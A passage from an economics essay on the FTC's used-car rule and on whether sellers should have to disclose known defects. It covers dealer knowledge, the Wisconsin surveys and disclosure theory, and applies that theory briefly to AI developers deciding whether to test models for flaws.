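| Staff proposal, 1978 | Inspect the engine and report the result |
| Independent dealers' proposal, 1979 | Nothing, because he only suspected a defect |
| Optional inspection, 1980 | Inspect the engine and report any defect, or state that he had not rated it |
| Rule adopted in 1981 | Disclose a defect if a reasonable person would have concluded from the knock that there was one |
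| Final rule, 1984 | Nothing, so long as he did not misrepresent the engine's condition |

### What dealers know, and what they would rather not know

The 1984 decision rests on a chain of premises, the first being that dealers often don't know of specific defects. In 1981 the Commission had inferred that they do, because dealers appraise cars before buying them, can back out of an auction purchase if they find serious problems, and discover more faults while cleaning and repairing.

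By 1984 the Federal Trade Commission no longer accepted the inference that a dealer who inspects a car knows its defects. A dealer can judge roughly what a car is worth by walking around it and taking it for a test drive, but he can't tell which part is about to fail. A rough estimate is enough for him because most of his customers will inspect the car no more closely than he did.

Even careful inspection misses many defects. Detroit II, a company that provided warranties through about 20 dealers in Florida, reported that slightly over half of its buyers had a mechanical problem within 45 days of the sale, although the dealers had inspected the cars and repaired every defect they knew of. The company surveyed about 500 cars but did not explain how. Some of the faults may have developed after the sale.

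The Commission found that the evidence did not support the belief that dealers ordinarily know about specific defects, and that this belief "may well be incorrect." Some dealers clearly did know. One salesman testified that certain dealers hid known defects from their own sales staff so that the staff would present the cars in a positive light. The 1981 rule addressed this tactic by counting the knowledge of a dealer's employees as well as his own, but it would not have helped against a dealer who arranged for nobody to know.

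The Commission's next premise concerned that kind of dealer. Under the 1981 rule, an honest dealer who inspected a car and found a cracked engine block had to advertise the fact in the window. A dealer who avoided inspecting could leave the space blank, and his blank would be honest too. The rule therefore put dealers who looked at a disadvantage and might lead to fewer inspections. (Economists have since modelled sellers who avoid tests for this reason.)

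NADA had argued the opposite, that the rule would in effect force dealers to inspect, because conscientious dealers would want to protect themselves against accusations that they had overlooked something. Both predictions could come true, for different dealers. A dealer who worried about how a court would read "reasonable person" might inspect every car, while one who expected no trouble from the courts would be better off not inspecting. In that case, the more careful dealers would bear most of the rule's costs.

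### Five ways to leave a sticker blank

If many dealers had nothing to disclose, buyers would see many blank stickers. The Federal Trade Commission identified five situations in which a dealer might list no known defects.

| What the dealer did | Does the car have a defect? | Did he break the 1981 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected and correctly found nothing | No | No |
| Inspected and missed a defect | Yes | No |
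| Did not inspect a defective car | Yes | No, unless he had other facts that pointed to the defect |
| Did not inspect a sound car | No | No |
| Knew of a defect and left it out | Yes | Yes |

The dealer with the knocking engine belongs in the third row, along with dealers who suspected nothing. A buyer reading the sticker could not tell whether the dealer had suspected a defect, or which of the five rows applied.

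The Commission feared that buyers would take a blank to mean "no defects". Salespeople could encourage the mistake by truthfully pointing out that they had to disclose any problem they knew of. This would do most harm in an "as is" sale, because a buyer who believed the car was sound might see no need for a warranty or for her own mechanic. The 1981 sticker carried a warning that a car with no disclosed defects might still have some, but the Commission had no evidence that the warning would work. It thought a buyer comparing a car with a listed defect to one with none listed would find it hard not to conclude that the second was better.

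Salesmen already often kept quiet about defects without any such rule. Two motoring clubs, in Northern California and Missouri, had examined 216 cars that their members were thinking of buying and found 1,312 defects. Salesmen had mentioned the condition of the faulty part in only 87 cases, describing 60 of the parts as needing repair and 26 as good or probably all right. The clubs' figures do not show how many of the other 1,225 defects the salesmen knew about, and a buyer looking at a blank sticker would not have been able to tell either.

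The defects box also conflicted with the advice on the rest of the sticker, which was not to rely on the dealer's account of the car. The Commission thought a dealer's list of defects would encourage buyers to do so. Surveys from Wisconsin, which already had an inspection and disclosure law, had not shown clear benefits, and this counted strongly against the duty.

### Proving that a dealer knew

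To win a case under the 1981 rule, the Commission would have had to prove that the car was defective, that the defect existed at the time of sale, and that the dealer or someone who worked for him knew about it.

Defining a defect was difficult. Eight of the rule's 24 criteria for a defect used relative terms such as "abnormal" and "improper", and one excluded "normal seepage" from oil leaks. Dealers complained that they could not tell seepage from a leak, and the Commission expected to have the same trouble in court.

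The second requirement is also the main obstacle for a buyer who relies on an implied warranty, since a car can develop a new fault at any time. But that buyer does not also have to prove what the dealer knew.

The hardest part of enforcing the rule was proving that a dealer knew of a defect. The rule did not require dealers to keep inspection records, and the Commission doubted that dishonest dealers would keep them even if it did. Without records, the Commission could pursue only blatant defects, such as body rust and bald tyres, or rely on constructive knowledge. Blatant defects are easy to prove largely because anyone can see them, so buyers need the least help with them.

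Relying on constructive knowledge could have led to the compulsory inspection that the Commission had rejected in 1979. A case would begin with facts the dealer had, such as the knock, and ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. But a judge who was sure that the dealer had been careless might go on to ask what an inspection would have revealed, and then hold that the dealer should have known of the defect and therefore should have inspected the car. Dealers would then have to inspect every car to be safe. The Commission could not prevent this by choosing its own cases carefully, because the sticker was part of the sales contract and buyers could sue on it themselves.

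The Commission said that proving the maker knew of a defect was among the hardest parts of its cases against carmakers, even though thousands of cars shared one manufacturing defect, the maker had a regular system for reporting problems, and engineers had established the cause. With a used-car dealer, the Commission would have to prove knowledge again for each car, without any of those advantages. An AI developer that supplies the same model to every customer is closer to the carmaker than to the dealer in this respect.

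### The CALPIRG tests

The best evidence that dealers withheld what they knew came from the California Public Interest Research Group (CALPIRG), a consumer organisation. Its volunteers posed as buyers, took cars from dealers' lots to a diagnostic centre, and returned with a written report. They discussed the report with the salesperson, then broke off negotiations. A second volunteer then went to the same dealer and showed interest in the same car.

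In 75 of 101 completed tests, the dealer did not give the second shopper the information about defects that the first shopper had provided. In 47 of those cases, the second shopper dealt with the same salesman who had discussed the report with the first, so the salesman almost certainly knew about it.

The Commission accepted that the results suggested dealers don't disclose defects they have been told about. It would not infer from them how often dealers ordinarily know of defects, which seems right, since CALPIRG itself had told the dealers about these ones. But the tests do count against the idea that dealers stay silent only because they know of no defects.

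CALPIRG also produced some of the best evidence on the other side. Before running its tests, it sent the same cars to several diagnostic centres to find out which were reliable. Three cars went through six diagnoses each, which turned up 63 problems in total, 31 of them in only one report. At least five of the six diagnosticians agreed on just one problem, a worn front tyre. Two other cars went through five diagnoses each, which turned up 36 problems, 14 of them in only one report. All five agreed about a dirty air filter.

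Many of these problems were small, so the figures may exaggerate how often mechanics would disagree about a cracked engine block. But the diagnosticians also disagreed about brakes. One wanted them replaced immediately, another thought they would need work soon, and a third estimated that the linings had 5,000 miles left. In another case, two found a leaking seal on the left side of the rear axle and a third found it on the right.

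This makes the result of the shopping tests harder to interpret. Each dealer had received a report that other diagnosticians might not have confirmed, and some salesmen may have kept quiet because they did not believe it. If so, they would have had nothing to disclose under a standard of actual knowledge. Under constructive knowledge, their duty to disclose would depend on whether a reasonable person would have believed the report, which is unclear given how little the diagnosticians agreed.

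The Commission thought test shopping, the method CALPIRG used, was the only reliable way to catch violators. Counting complaints would not work, because so many cars develop unexpected faults that an honest but unlucky dealer would look much like a dishonest one. But the Commission judged test shopping costly and intrusive, and worried that a dealer would have to revise his sticker, or take the car off sale, whenever a shopper alleged a fault.

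### The case for the duty

Supporters of the 1981 rule thought dealers were exaggerating how hard it would be to follow. In *The Used-Car Rule*, a column from before the 1982 votes, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader stressed that dealers would only have to tell buyers about the major defects they knew of, not inspect cars or guarantee them. He quoted Virginia Knauer, President Reagan's consumer adviser, who argued that the rule could help honest dealers market their cars, since less scrupulous competitors were underselling them.

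Knauer was thinking of two dealers who both know that their engines are bad, only one of whom admits it. A duty to disclose does help the honest dealer in that case, provided that someone enforces it. The later Commission was thinking of one dealer who inspects and another who deliberately doesn't. Knauer's argument doesn't apply there, because the duty hurts the dealer who inspects.

Pat Goss, a mechanic with 23 years' experience, answered the complaint about vague terms more directly. He told Congress that an engine either leaks oil or it does not, and that thousands of mechanics reach such conclusions every day. He had a point about much of the sticker's list of possible defects. The current list includes tyre tread less than 2/32 of an inch deep, which anyone can measure. But the rule also distinguished a leak from normal seepage, which took judgement, and CALPIRG's diagnosticians had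 shown how much such judgements can differ.

According to the Mulock briefing, the Commission tried to answer fears that the rule would force dealers to inspect. While Congress was considering the veto, the Commission promised never to take action against a dealer for failing to inspect, and to enforce the rule only where it could show a repeated pattern of abuse. The promise did not bind buyers who sued on their own, but it meant that a dealer who chose not to inspect was safe from Commission action for that choice.

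When the commissioners voted to reopen the rule in 1983, Bailey objected that she knew of no new facts or changed circumstances that would justify reversing the earlier decision, and her colleague Michael Pertschuk objected on similar grounds. They were right that most of the evidence was old, but the Commission later relied on a survey of used-car buyers that it had not considered in 1981.

The Commission considered the question again when it reviewed the rule in the 1990s. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1995), six of the 26 comments it received included requests for written disclosure of known defects in every "as is" sale. The attorneys general of Alaska and Illinois and a national association of consumer agencies were among those who asked for this. The Commission replied that nobody had offered new evidence that such a duty would produce reliable information or that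 it could enforce one efficiently, and it kept its 1984 position. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted the duty, who had few ways of gathering that evidence while no federal duty was in force.

State officials and consumer groups tried again during the next review. FI Showroom's *Consumer Advocates Critical of FTC's Used Car Rule Proposals* (2013) quotes Rosemary Shahan, president of Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, who had hoped the FTC would make dealers disclose the defects they know about. The state attorneys general called the existing sticker "archaic" and wanted it to include each car's history. NADA's chairman answered that buyers gain nothing when dealers must disclose information that may be inaccurate or that they may not have. That is a reasonable objection to making dealers vouch for someone else's history report, but it is much weaker against Shahan's proposal,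 which covered only what the dealer already knows.

Her proposal also avoids the premise that dealers often know little, since a dealer who knows nothing would have nothing to write. CALPIRG's tests suggest that buyers would learn something from dealers who do know of defects, if the duty could make those dealers disclose them. The supporters had no comparable answer to the problem of blank stickers or to the advantage they give a dealer who avoids looking for defects.

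The Commission raised a possible remedy in May 1976, when it asked the public whether dealers should disclose known defects and also say whether they had inspected each car. Buyers could then have told a car whose inspection found no defects from one the dealer had not inspected, though they would still have had to trust the dealer's word and the mechanic's skill. The optional inspection plan of 1980 offered much the same distinction through its "No Rating" column, but a number of commenters expected dealers to mark every system "No Rating", particularly in "as is" sales.

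## Evidence from laws that made sellers disclose defects

Wisconsin was already making dealers inspect their cars while the Federal Trade Commission argued about whether to require it. *Market Discrimination Against the Poor and the Impact of Consumer Disclosure Laws* (McNeil, Nevin and colleagues, 1978) dates the Wisconsin requirement from October 1974. A dealer had to walk around each car, look under the bonnet, repair certain safety defects, and give the buyer, before she signed the contract, a written statement of what he had found.

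The Commission had two surveys showing how the law worked. Researchers later reanalysed both, so some of the studies of Wisconsin use the same data and are not independent of one another.

### Buyers before and after the law

For the first survey, known as the Wisconsin Study, the Center for Public Representation, a nonprofit in Madison, sent questionnaires to more than 5,000 used-car buyers. Some had bought their cars in Wisconsin, either in the two years before the law took effect or in the two years after. The others had bought in Iowa, which required a car to pass a safety inspection before its new owner could drive it, or in Minnesota, which required neither inspection nor disclosure.

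After Wisconsin required car dealers to disclose defects, the share of their customers who knew of a defect before purchase rose from 28.1 to 38.7 percent, and the share who had learned of one from the dealer rose from 1 to 9 percent. The Federal Trade Commission cited these figures in 1981 in support of its own disclosure rule, but by 1984 it called the study that produced them inconclusive. It now gave more weight to Minnesota, where 40.7 percent of dealers' customers knew of a defect without any such law. The share of Wisconsin buyers who felt they had lacked information about the car's mechanical condition had also fallen only from about 32 to 28.5 percent.

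The Minnesota figure does not show whether the law failed, because there was no matching survey of Minnesota buyers from before 1974. If Minnesota buyers had always known more about their cars, the law may have brought Wisconsin buyers up to the same level. If awareness was rising in both states, the law may have done nothing. The rise from 1 to 9 percent is better evidence for the law because it concerns what dealers told buyers.

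About three quarters of the people who received a questionnaire did not return it. The researchers telephoned 50 non-respondents from each of the four groups and found that their experiences were similar to those of people who had replied. That makes serious bias from non-response less likely, but buyers from before the law also had to remember older purchases.

McNeil and colleagues reanalysed the same survey, allowing for buyers' age, income and education, and found no clear change in awareness after the law. They included people who had bought from private sellers, whom the law did not cover, so any effect on dealers' customers would have been diluted. They also suggest that dealers may have repaired some defects to avoid listing them. If so, the law could have improved the cars without making buyers more aware of defects.

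Buyers may also have paid less after the law. Relative to a trade price guide, people who bought in Wisconsin before the law paid about 12 percent more than those who bought afterwards, once the figures are adjusted for the car's age and purchase price. Without that adjustment, the difference is about 5 percent, which could easily be chance. The adjustment is also awkward because the purchase price is part of the measure being explained. After the law, Wisconsin buyers paid about the same relative to the guide as Minnesota buyers.

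### The national survey

The Commission ordered a second survey to record the state of the market before its rule took effect. Interviewers for this Baseline Survey telephoned people across the country between October 1979 and early 1980, calling extra households in Wisconsin. They completed 312 interviews there and 1,431 elsewhere. About 84 percent of eligible people took part, a far higher share than had answered the questionnaires.

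| Buyers' answers | Wisconsin | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of a problem before buying | 14% | 15% |
| Learned of a problem from the dealer | 3% | 4% |
| Had repairs done after the sale | 65% | 60% |
| Repaired problems they had not known of | 51% | 46% |
| Were very satisfied with the purchase | 62% | 63% |
| Were very dissatisfied with the purchase | 12% | 5% |

After several years of compulsory inspection, Wisconsin buyers seemed to know no more about their cars than buyers elsewhere, and more of them were very dissatisfied. The Commission thought these results further strengthened the case for dropping the duty to disclose.

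The sample included only 189 purchases in Wisconsin, so the 3 percent who had learned of a problem from the dealer were at most five or six people. A sample this small could easily fail to show an improvement of three or four percentage points in what buyers knew. It would probably have shown a 10-point advantage over the rest of the country, but Wisconsin buyers may have known less to begin with.

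The figures for later repairs are less damaging to the law than they look. People do not repair every fault, and Wisconsin owners repaired more of the faults they knew about, 83 percent against 71 percent elsewhere. In a footnote, the Commission allowed for this. In Wisconsin, 83 percent of the 14 percent who knew of a problem comes to about 12 percent of buyers. Subtracting them from the 65 percent who had repairs done leaves 53 percent who repaired something they had not known about. If owners also repaired 83 percent of the problems they discovered later, then

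53 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 64 percent

of Wisconsin buyers discovered a problem after the sale. The same calculation for the rest of the country gives 49 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 69 percent. The adjusted figures therefore favour Wisconsin by five points, while the unadjusted ones in the Commission's main argument had favoured the other states by five. Neither difference is strong evidence about the law, since the states differed in other ways too.

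The survey also suggested that another part of Wisconsin's law worked, the rule that dealers put the warranty terms on a window sticker. Only 5 percent of Wisconsin buyers first learned of the warranty when they signed the contract, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. When buyers brought a car back with a problem, Wisconsin dealers fixed it or helped pay in 78 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent elsewhere. But the inspection results were on a form that most dealers handed over with the contract. Wisconsin moved them to the window sticker in 1983, too late for either survey to cover the change.

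### Did sellers know more than buyers?

A duty to disclose known defects can help only if sellers know more than buyers do. Lacko, an economist on the Commission's staff, used the Baseline Survey to test whether sellers did in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market* (1986).

The test compares cars bought through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives. Someone who advertises a car will probably never deal with the buyer again. If she knows her car is good, she has no easy way to convince a stranger, so she may keep it, as in Akerlof's model. She can tell a friend the truth and be believed, because lying could end the friendship. If sellers know more than buyers, cars bought through advertisements should turn out worse than cars bought from friends; otherwise, the two groups should turn out much the same.

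Buyers of cars up to seven years old had spent about the same on repairs whether they bought through advertisements ($108 on average) or from friends or relatives ($112). For cars eight to fifteen years old, the averages were $265 and $80. Of these older cars, 62 percent of those bought through advertisements had needed repairs, compared with 37 percent of those bought from friends or relatives. The differences remained after Lacko allowed for age, mileage, the model's reputation and the condition of the body.

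Lacko also looked at prices to check whether newer cars had turned out alike because buyers knew as much as sellers. Buyers paid about 8 percent more for each extra point they gave the car's body and interior on a ten-point scale. They did not pay more for cars that later proved mechanically sound, even when they bought from friends. Lacko concludes that neither side knew much about the mechanical condition of newer cars. This is reasonable, but the groups were fairly small, so the study could have missed real differences, and friends may not charge each other the market price.

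Studies of pickup trucks give some support to the split by age. As Lacko recounts, in 1982 Eric Bond compared trucks bought used with trucks still owned by their first buyers, and found no difference in major engine repairs after adjusting for age and mileage. Michael Pratt and George Hoffer objected in 1984 that recently traded trucks did need more repairs, but they had not adjusted for age and mileage. When Bond repeated their test, he found the difference only in trucks more than ten years old. Owners of old vehicles have had more time to learn their faults, which may be why sellers of old cars and trucks have the advantage over buyers.

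If so, requiring sellers to disclose known defects would reveal little about newer cars. It would reveal more about older ones, but the clearest problem was in private sales through advertisements, which such laws usually don't cover. Older cars bought from dealers who sold both new and used cars were about as good as those bought from friends. Lacko thinks this may be because dealers care about their reputations.

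Lacko found no sign, on any measure of quality, that Wisconsin's law had improved the cars dealers sold there. Prices were no higher than elsewhere, so he also found no sign that dealers had passed on the cost of inspections.

The test was weakest for older cars, where disclosure could do the most good, because the sample contained only 13 of them from Wisconsin dealers. Average quality is also an imperfect measure of how well a disclosure law works. A dealer who describes a bad car's faults and sells it cheaply has served the law's purpose, but the sale lowers the average. Lacko partly answers this objection by showing that the prices of newer cars reflected their mechanical condition no better in Wisconsin than elsewhere.

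His argument about the timing of disclosure is less convincing. He argues that news of an important defect should affect a buyer even late in the transaction, and that she could have asked for the form earlier. But a buyer who has already chosen a car and agreed a price may not study a form that arrives with the contract. The survey's results on warranties suggest that earlier disclosure can matter, although a warranty is much easier to describe accurately than the condition of a gearbox.

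### What poorer buyers got

McNeil and colleagues also asked whether the law helped poorer buyers as much as richer ones. Critics of disclosure laws had argued that poorer buyers would be less able to use the information, so the laws might even widen the gap.

The researchers report that buyers with incomes under $6,000 paid about 10 percent more, relative to the trade guide, than those with incomes over $24,000, though their estimate for each step on the income scale implies a gap nearer 7 percent. Like the price drop after the law, this gap is clear only after the adjustment for the car's age and price. Wisconsin's law did not change the gap.

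Poorer buyers were no less likely than richer ones to know of defects before purchase, and no more likely to discover them afterwards. Among buyers who discovered a defect, 44 percent of the lowest income group paid for repairs within three months, compared with 26 percent of the highest. This was partly because poorer buyers had older cars. But after allowing for the car's age, poorer buyers complained to dealers more often than richer ones, and dealers were still less likely to pay for their repairs.

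The survey does not show why, but the researchers suggest that poorer buyers may have been less skilled at bargaining, or that a few dealers may have sought them out, offering easy credit and ignoring the law. State inspectors could intervene in disputes, but few buyers asked them to. Skidmore (1978), in *The Used Car Rip-Off*, reports that only 6 of about 220 people who complained had contacted a public agency. A buyer could learn about a bad gearbox from a disclosure form, but she still had to persuade the dealer to lower the price or pay for the repair.

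### Sellers who chose to disclose

Later studies of online sales and wholesale auctions are more encouraging. They examine disclosure that no law required, so they show whether information helps buyers and sellers, but not whether a legal duty to disclose would produce that information.

Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, studied more than 80,000 listings on eBay Motors, an online market where about three quarters of the cars went to buyers in another state. Most of these buyers had to bid before seeing the car. Sellers could post photographs, repair invoices and detailed descriptions, and the listing became part of the bargain. A buyer collecting a car could compare it with the listing before paying, and serious misrepresentation was fraud.

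Listings with more photographs brought higher prices. Having ten photographs instead of nine was associated with a price about 1.75 percent higher, or roughly $190 on an average car. The pattern held when Lewis compared different cars sold by the same dealer, so better dealers taking more photographs cannot fully explain it. Photographs mattered more for older cars and less for cars under warranty, as one would expect if buyers used them to judge the risk of a bad purchase.

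A seller might take more photographs of a good car because it looks better. To test whether disclosure itself affected prices, Lewis looked at dealers who adopted software that made listings easier to produce. They then posted more photographs and got higher prices. The test assumes that their cars did not improve at the same time, and Lewis checked and found no sign that they had.

Lewis uses an example to show how the cost of disclosure matters. In it, three types of car are equally common, and competition among buyers lets sellers charge a car's full value to a buyer. Proving a car's type costs $400.

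| Car | Worth to seller | Worth to buyer | Seller's proceeds if she proves its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $2,000 | $2,500 | $2,100 |
| Middling | $1,500 | $1,800 | $1,400 |
| Poor | $1,000 | $1,100 | $700 |

The owner of the good car proves its quality and sells, but the owner of the middling car would lose money by doing the same. If she stays silent, buyers cannot tell her car, worth $1,800 to them, from a poor one worth $1,100. They will pay only the average, $1,450, so she keeps it. The poor car sells for $1,100 with nothing disclosed. If proof cost only $250, the owner of the middling car would receive $1,550 after paying for it and would sell too. Cheaper disclosure can therefore bring decent cars back to the market, even if the owners of poor ones still say nothing.

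The photographs can show rust, worn seats or a receipt for a new gearbox, but they cannot show hidden defects such as a worn bearing. Lewis mainly measured how much sellers posted and what buyers bid, not whether buyers were happier with their cars a year later.

### Condition reports at wholesale auctions

The best evidence that disclosure can change a market comes from an experiment at wholesale car auctions, where dealers buy stock from other dealers, rental companies and leasing firms. *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, 2010) reports that up to 12 auctions run at once and each lasts about 45 seconds. Bidders have little time to examine a car, and those bidding online cannot examine it at all.

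The auction house had technicians inspect cars and write standard reports. Each report gave a grade from 1 (rough) to 5 (clean) and an estimate of the cost of cosmetic repairs. For the experiment, the auction house published a random selection of these reports. The appendix to *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, 2014) lists one week in which the auction house published reports on 222 inspected cars and withheld them on 237. Because chance determined which cars were in each group, a difference in results is much easier to attribute to the reports than in the Wisconsin surveys.

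Publishing reports raised sellers' expected revenue, with the largest gains for cars with the best and the worst grades. The researchers attribute this to bidders' different needs. A dealer in a rich neighbourhood wants clean cars, while one in a poor neighbourhood may want a rough car that his customers can afford. Without reports, they may waste time bidding on the wrong cars. Suppose there is one clean car and one rough one, with two dealers looking for each, and all four choose an auction at random. The two who want the clean car will both end up at its auction only one time in four. With reports, each pair can go straight to the car they want and compete for it. The published version, *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, 2015), finds that both good and bad news increased competition and revenue.

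This result weakens the assumption that sellers of bad cars must lose by disclosing defects, at least when some buyers want bad cars at the right price. But a family that needs one reliable car cannot use a bad report the way professional dealers can, because dealers can estimate repair costs and move to another auction in seconds. The reports also left out the car's mechanical condition, except for any peculiar engine noises technicians noted.

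### When disclosure helped

Disclosure helped most clearly when buyers could check the facts or rely on an independent inspection, as on eBay and at the auctions. Those buyers also had the information before they bid, so they could offer a different price or choose another car. The experiment with AI buyers had similar advantages, because participants saw accurate information about each system before deciding whether to use it. In Wisconsin, buyers usually received the dealer's own account of a car they had already chosen, and the poorest buyers had trouble getting dealers to fix defects.

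These differences occurred together, so the studies cannot show how much each one mattered. Early disclosure might have made Wisconsin's inspection results more useful, but it would not have made the inspections more thorough. The successes on eBay and at the auctions also do not show that disclosure works for faults that are expensive or impossible to find, because most of what sellers disclosed there was visible damage, equipment or paperwork. The evidence on hidden mechanical defects comes mainly from Wisconsin, where any benefit was too small or too uncertain for the surveys to establish.

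## Silence and testing when the seller may not know

Sellers on eBay Motors posted photographs and repair invoices although no law required it. According to the unraveling argument, every seller who knows the quality of her product can be expected to disclose it, even if the quality is poor, so a duty to disclose known defects would add nothing.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may withhold information but may not lie. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got more money. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he might as well tell them the true number. Grossman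 found that full disclosure occurs even when the seller has the most to gain from misleading people, as a monopolist whose customers have never bought from him before and never will again.

The argument has several premises. Buyers must know that the seller knows the quality of what he is selling. He must be able to prove what he tells them, as a diamond seller can by letting someone weigh the stone. Disclosure must also cost him little, since an owner who has to spend $400 to prove that her car is decent may prefer to keep quiet. Finally, buyers must agree on which products are better. The wholesale car dealers did not, since some of them wanted rough cars.

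Full disclosure also depends on buyers noticing a seller's silence and assuming the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derives this result by assuming that the buyer can detect any withholding. Withholding is easy to detect with apples, but a house can have so many defects that a buyer does not know what to ask about. Grossman concedes this in a footnote and says that disclosure laws are presumably meant to solve the problem. He still doubts that broad laws would help, because a seller who fears lawsuits may disclose so much that buyers cannot pick out what matters.

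Sellers have less reason to disclose when some buyers don't consider that a product might be harmful. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that disclosure becomes less likely as more buyers are unaware that the product might have a harmful side. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of buyers who always assume the product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose voluntarily.

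### When buyers cannot tell whether the seller knows

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller is informed. In his model, some sellers have no information and cannot prove it. A seller with bad news can therefore stay silent and hope that buyers think he is uninformed.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A seller is uninformed with probability *q*, and a silent seller's product sells at price *t*. An informed seller does better by disclosing quality above *t* and staying silent about quality below it.

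The silent sellers are then a mixture. The uninformed make up a share *q* of all sellers, and their average quality is ½. The informed sellers with quality below *t* make up a share (1 − *q*)*t*, and their average quality is *t*/2. Buyers who price silence correctly pay the average of the whole silent group:

*t* = [*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*].

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

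*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

If one seller in four is uninformed, √*q* is ½ and *t* is ⅓. Out of 100 sellers, 25 don't know the quality of their product, which is ½ on average. Of the 75 who do know, the third with the worst products (25 sellers) stay silent, and the average quality of their products is ⅙. The two groups are equally large, so a silent seller's product is worth ⅓ on average, which is what buyers pay.

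| Sellers who are uninformed | Informed sellers who stay silent | Price of a silent seller's product | Silent sellers who really are uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | – |
| 1% | 9% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 25% | 33% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 81% | 47% | 0.47 | 90% |

A small share of uninformed sellers lets a larger share of informed ones conceal what they know. When only one seller in 100 is uninformed, 9 percent of the informed ones can stay silent and pass as uninformed. When most sellers are uninformed, nearly every informed seller with a below-average product stays silent, and buyers pay almost the full average price because they can infer so little from silence. Sellers with above-average products always disclose if they can.

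In the example with one uninformed seller in four, the uninformed sellers also lose money, because their products are worth ½ on average but sell for ⅓. They would gladly prove that they know nothing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider whether a firm could hire an auditor to certify its ignorance. They assume that it could not, because an auditor has no way to discover what the firm knows. The state is better able to find out, since it can demand documents and testimony under oath.

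A buyer could also ask the seller whether he has tested the product and got bad results. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that if the law makes him answer truthfully, he no longer has a right to stay silent. A rule of voluntary disclosure therefore has to let him lie in reply to that question.

Penalizing silence may not make sellers disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught rises. The example with one uninformed seller in four suggests why. Buyers will pay a silent seller more if they may get some of the money back. If an informed seller who stays silent can expect to repay half of any overpayment, the price buyers pay a silent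 seller rises from 0.33 to about 0.39, and more informed sellers stay silent. The damages give buyers some protection, but buyers learn about the defect only after buying the product.

### When the seller can choose to test

So far, which sellers are informed has been a matter of chance. In practice, a seller can often become informed by testing, and whether she tests may depend on what she would have to do with the result.

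Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound model is worth 100 to a deployer. A flawed one is worth 40 if the flaw is unknown and 60 if it is known to the deployer, who can then avoid using the model for the tasks it gets wrong. A test costs 5 and always finds the flaw if there is one. The developer must disclose the result of any test it runs, and deployers pay what they expect the model to be worth to them.

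If the developer tests, it can expect

½ × 100 + ½ × 60 − 5 = 75.

If it does not, it has nothing to disclose. Deployers who know that the duty is enforced take its silence to mean that it has not tested, and pay

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

So the developer tests. A bad result would cut its price from 70 to 60, but a good one would raise it to 100. On average the result is worth 10, twice what the test costs.

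Without the duty, the developer would have a stronger reason to test. Suppose the test costs 12, which is more than the information is worth. Under the duty, a developer that tests makes 80 − 12 = 68 on average, less than the 70 it would get without testing, so it doesn't test. Without the duty, a developer whom deployers believe to be uninformed can publish a good result and sell at 100, or hide a bad one and sell at 70. That averages 85, or 73 after paying for the test, so it tests. Once deployers realise this, a developer that publishes no result can no longer sell at 70. But a developer that stops testing then looks like one hiding a flaw, so it has to keep testing.

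Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, reaches the same conclusion more generally. Voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information before a sale, and compulsory disclosure is socially desirable when sellers acquire the information. Buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, because an oil company might not survey a farmer's field if it had to tell him what it found before buying the land.

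### When the developer gets only part of the benefit

Shavell's result depends on the seller having all the bargaining power. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, shows that a party who must disclose and share the gains from the deal tends to acquire too little information, because it pays the whole cost of a test but gets only part of the benefit.

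In the example, suppose the developer can charge only half of what the model is worth to a deployer, and the test costs 6. The information is still worth 10, so someone ought to run the test. Under the duty, however, the developer gets 40 − 6 = 34 if it tests and 35 if it doesn't, so it doesn't test.

Without the duty, a model sells for 50 after a good test result and for 35 if the developer hides a bad one, which averages 36.5 after the cost of the test. The freedom to stay silent therefore leads developers to test. Deployers come to expect testing and treat silence as a sign of a flaw that nobody has described to them. They will then pay only 20 for a silent developer's model, so unraveling leads a developer that finds a flaw to disclose it and charge 30.

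The duty prevents this by making ignorance believable. When the law punishes concealment effectively, deployers can assume that a silent developer has not tested, and they pay 35 for its model. The developer cannot prove that it has not tested if the law allows concealment. This difference remains even if testing is free, which is the case *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) analyses. Buyers will suspect that a silent seller has taken a free test unless the seller has a duty to disclose the result.

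Polinsky and Shavell find the same conflict in a market where firms set prices and consumers decide whether to buy. A duty to disclose leads to better use of whatever firms know, but firms choose to learn less. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under the duty gains exactly half of what its information is worth to society. Either requiring disclosure or allowing silence can be better, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

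The theory sometimes predicts less testing when there is no duty to disclose. Schweizer also considers bargaining in which one party's research reveals what the deal is worth to the other. He finds too little research under compulsory disclosure, but even less under voluntary disclosure. A developer that tests for flaws affecting its customers seems to fit this case.

### Credulous buyers, repairs and outsiders

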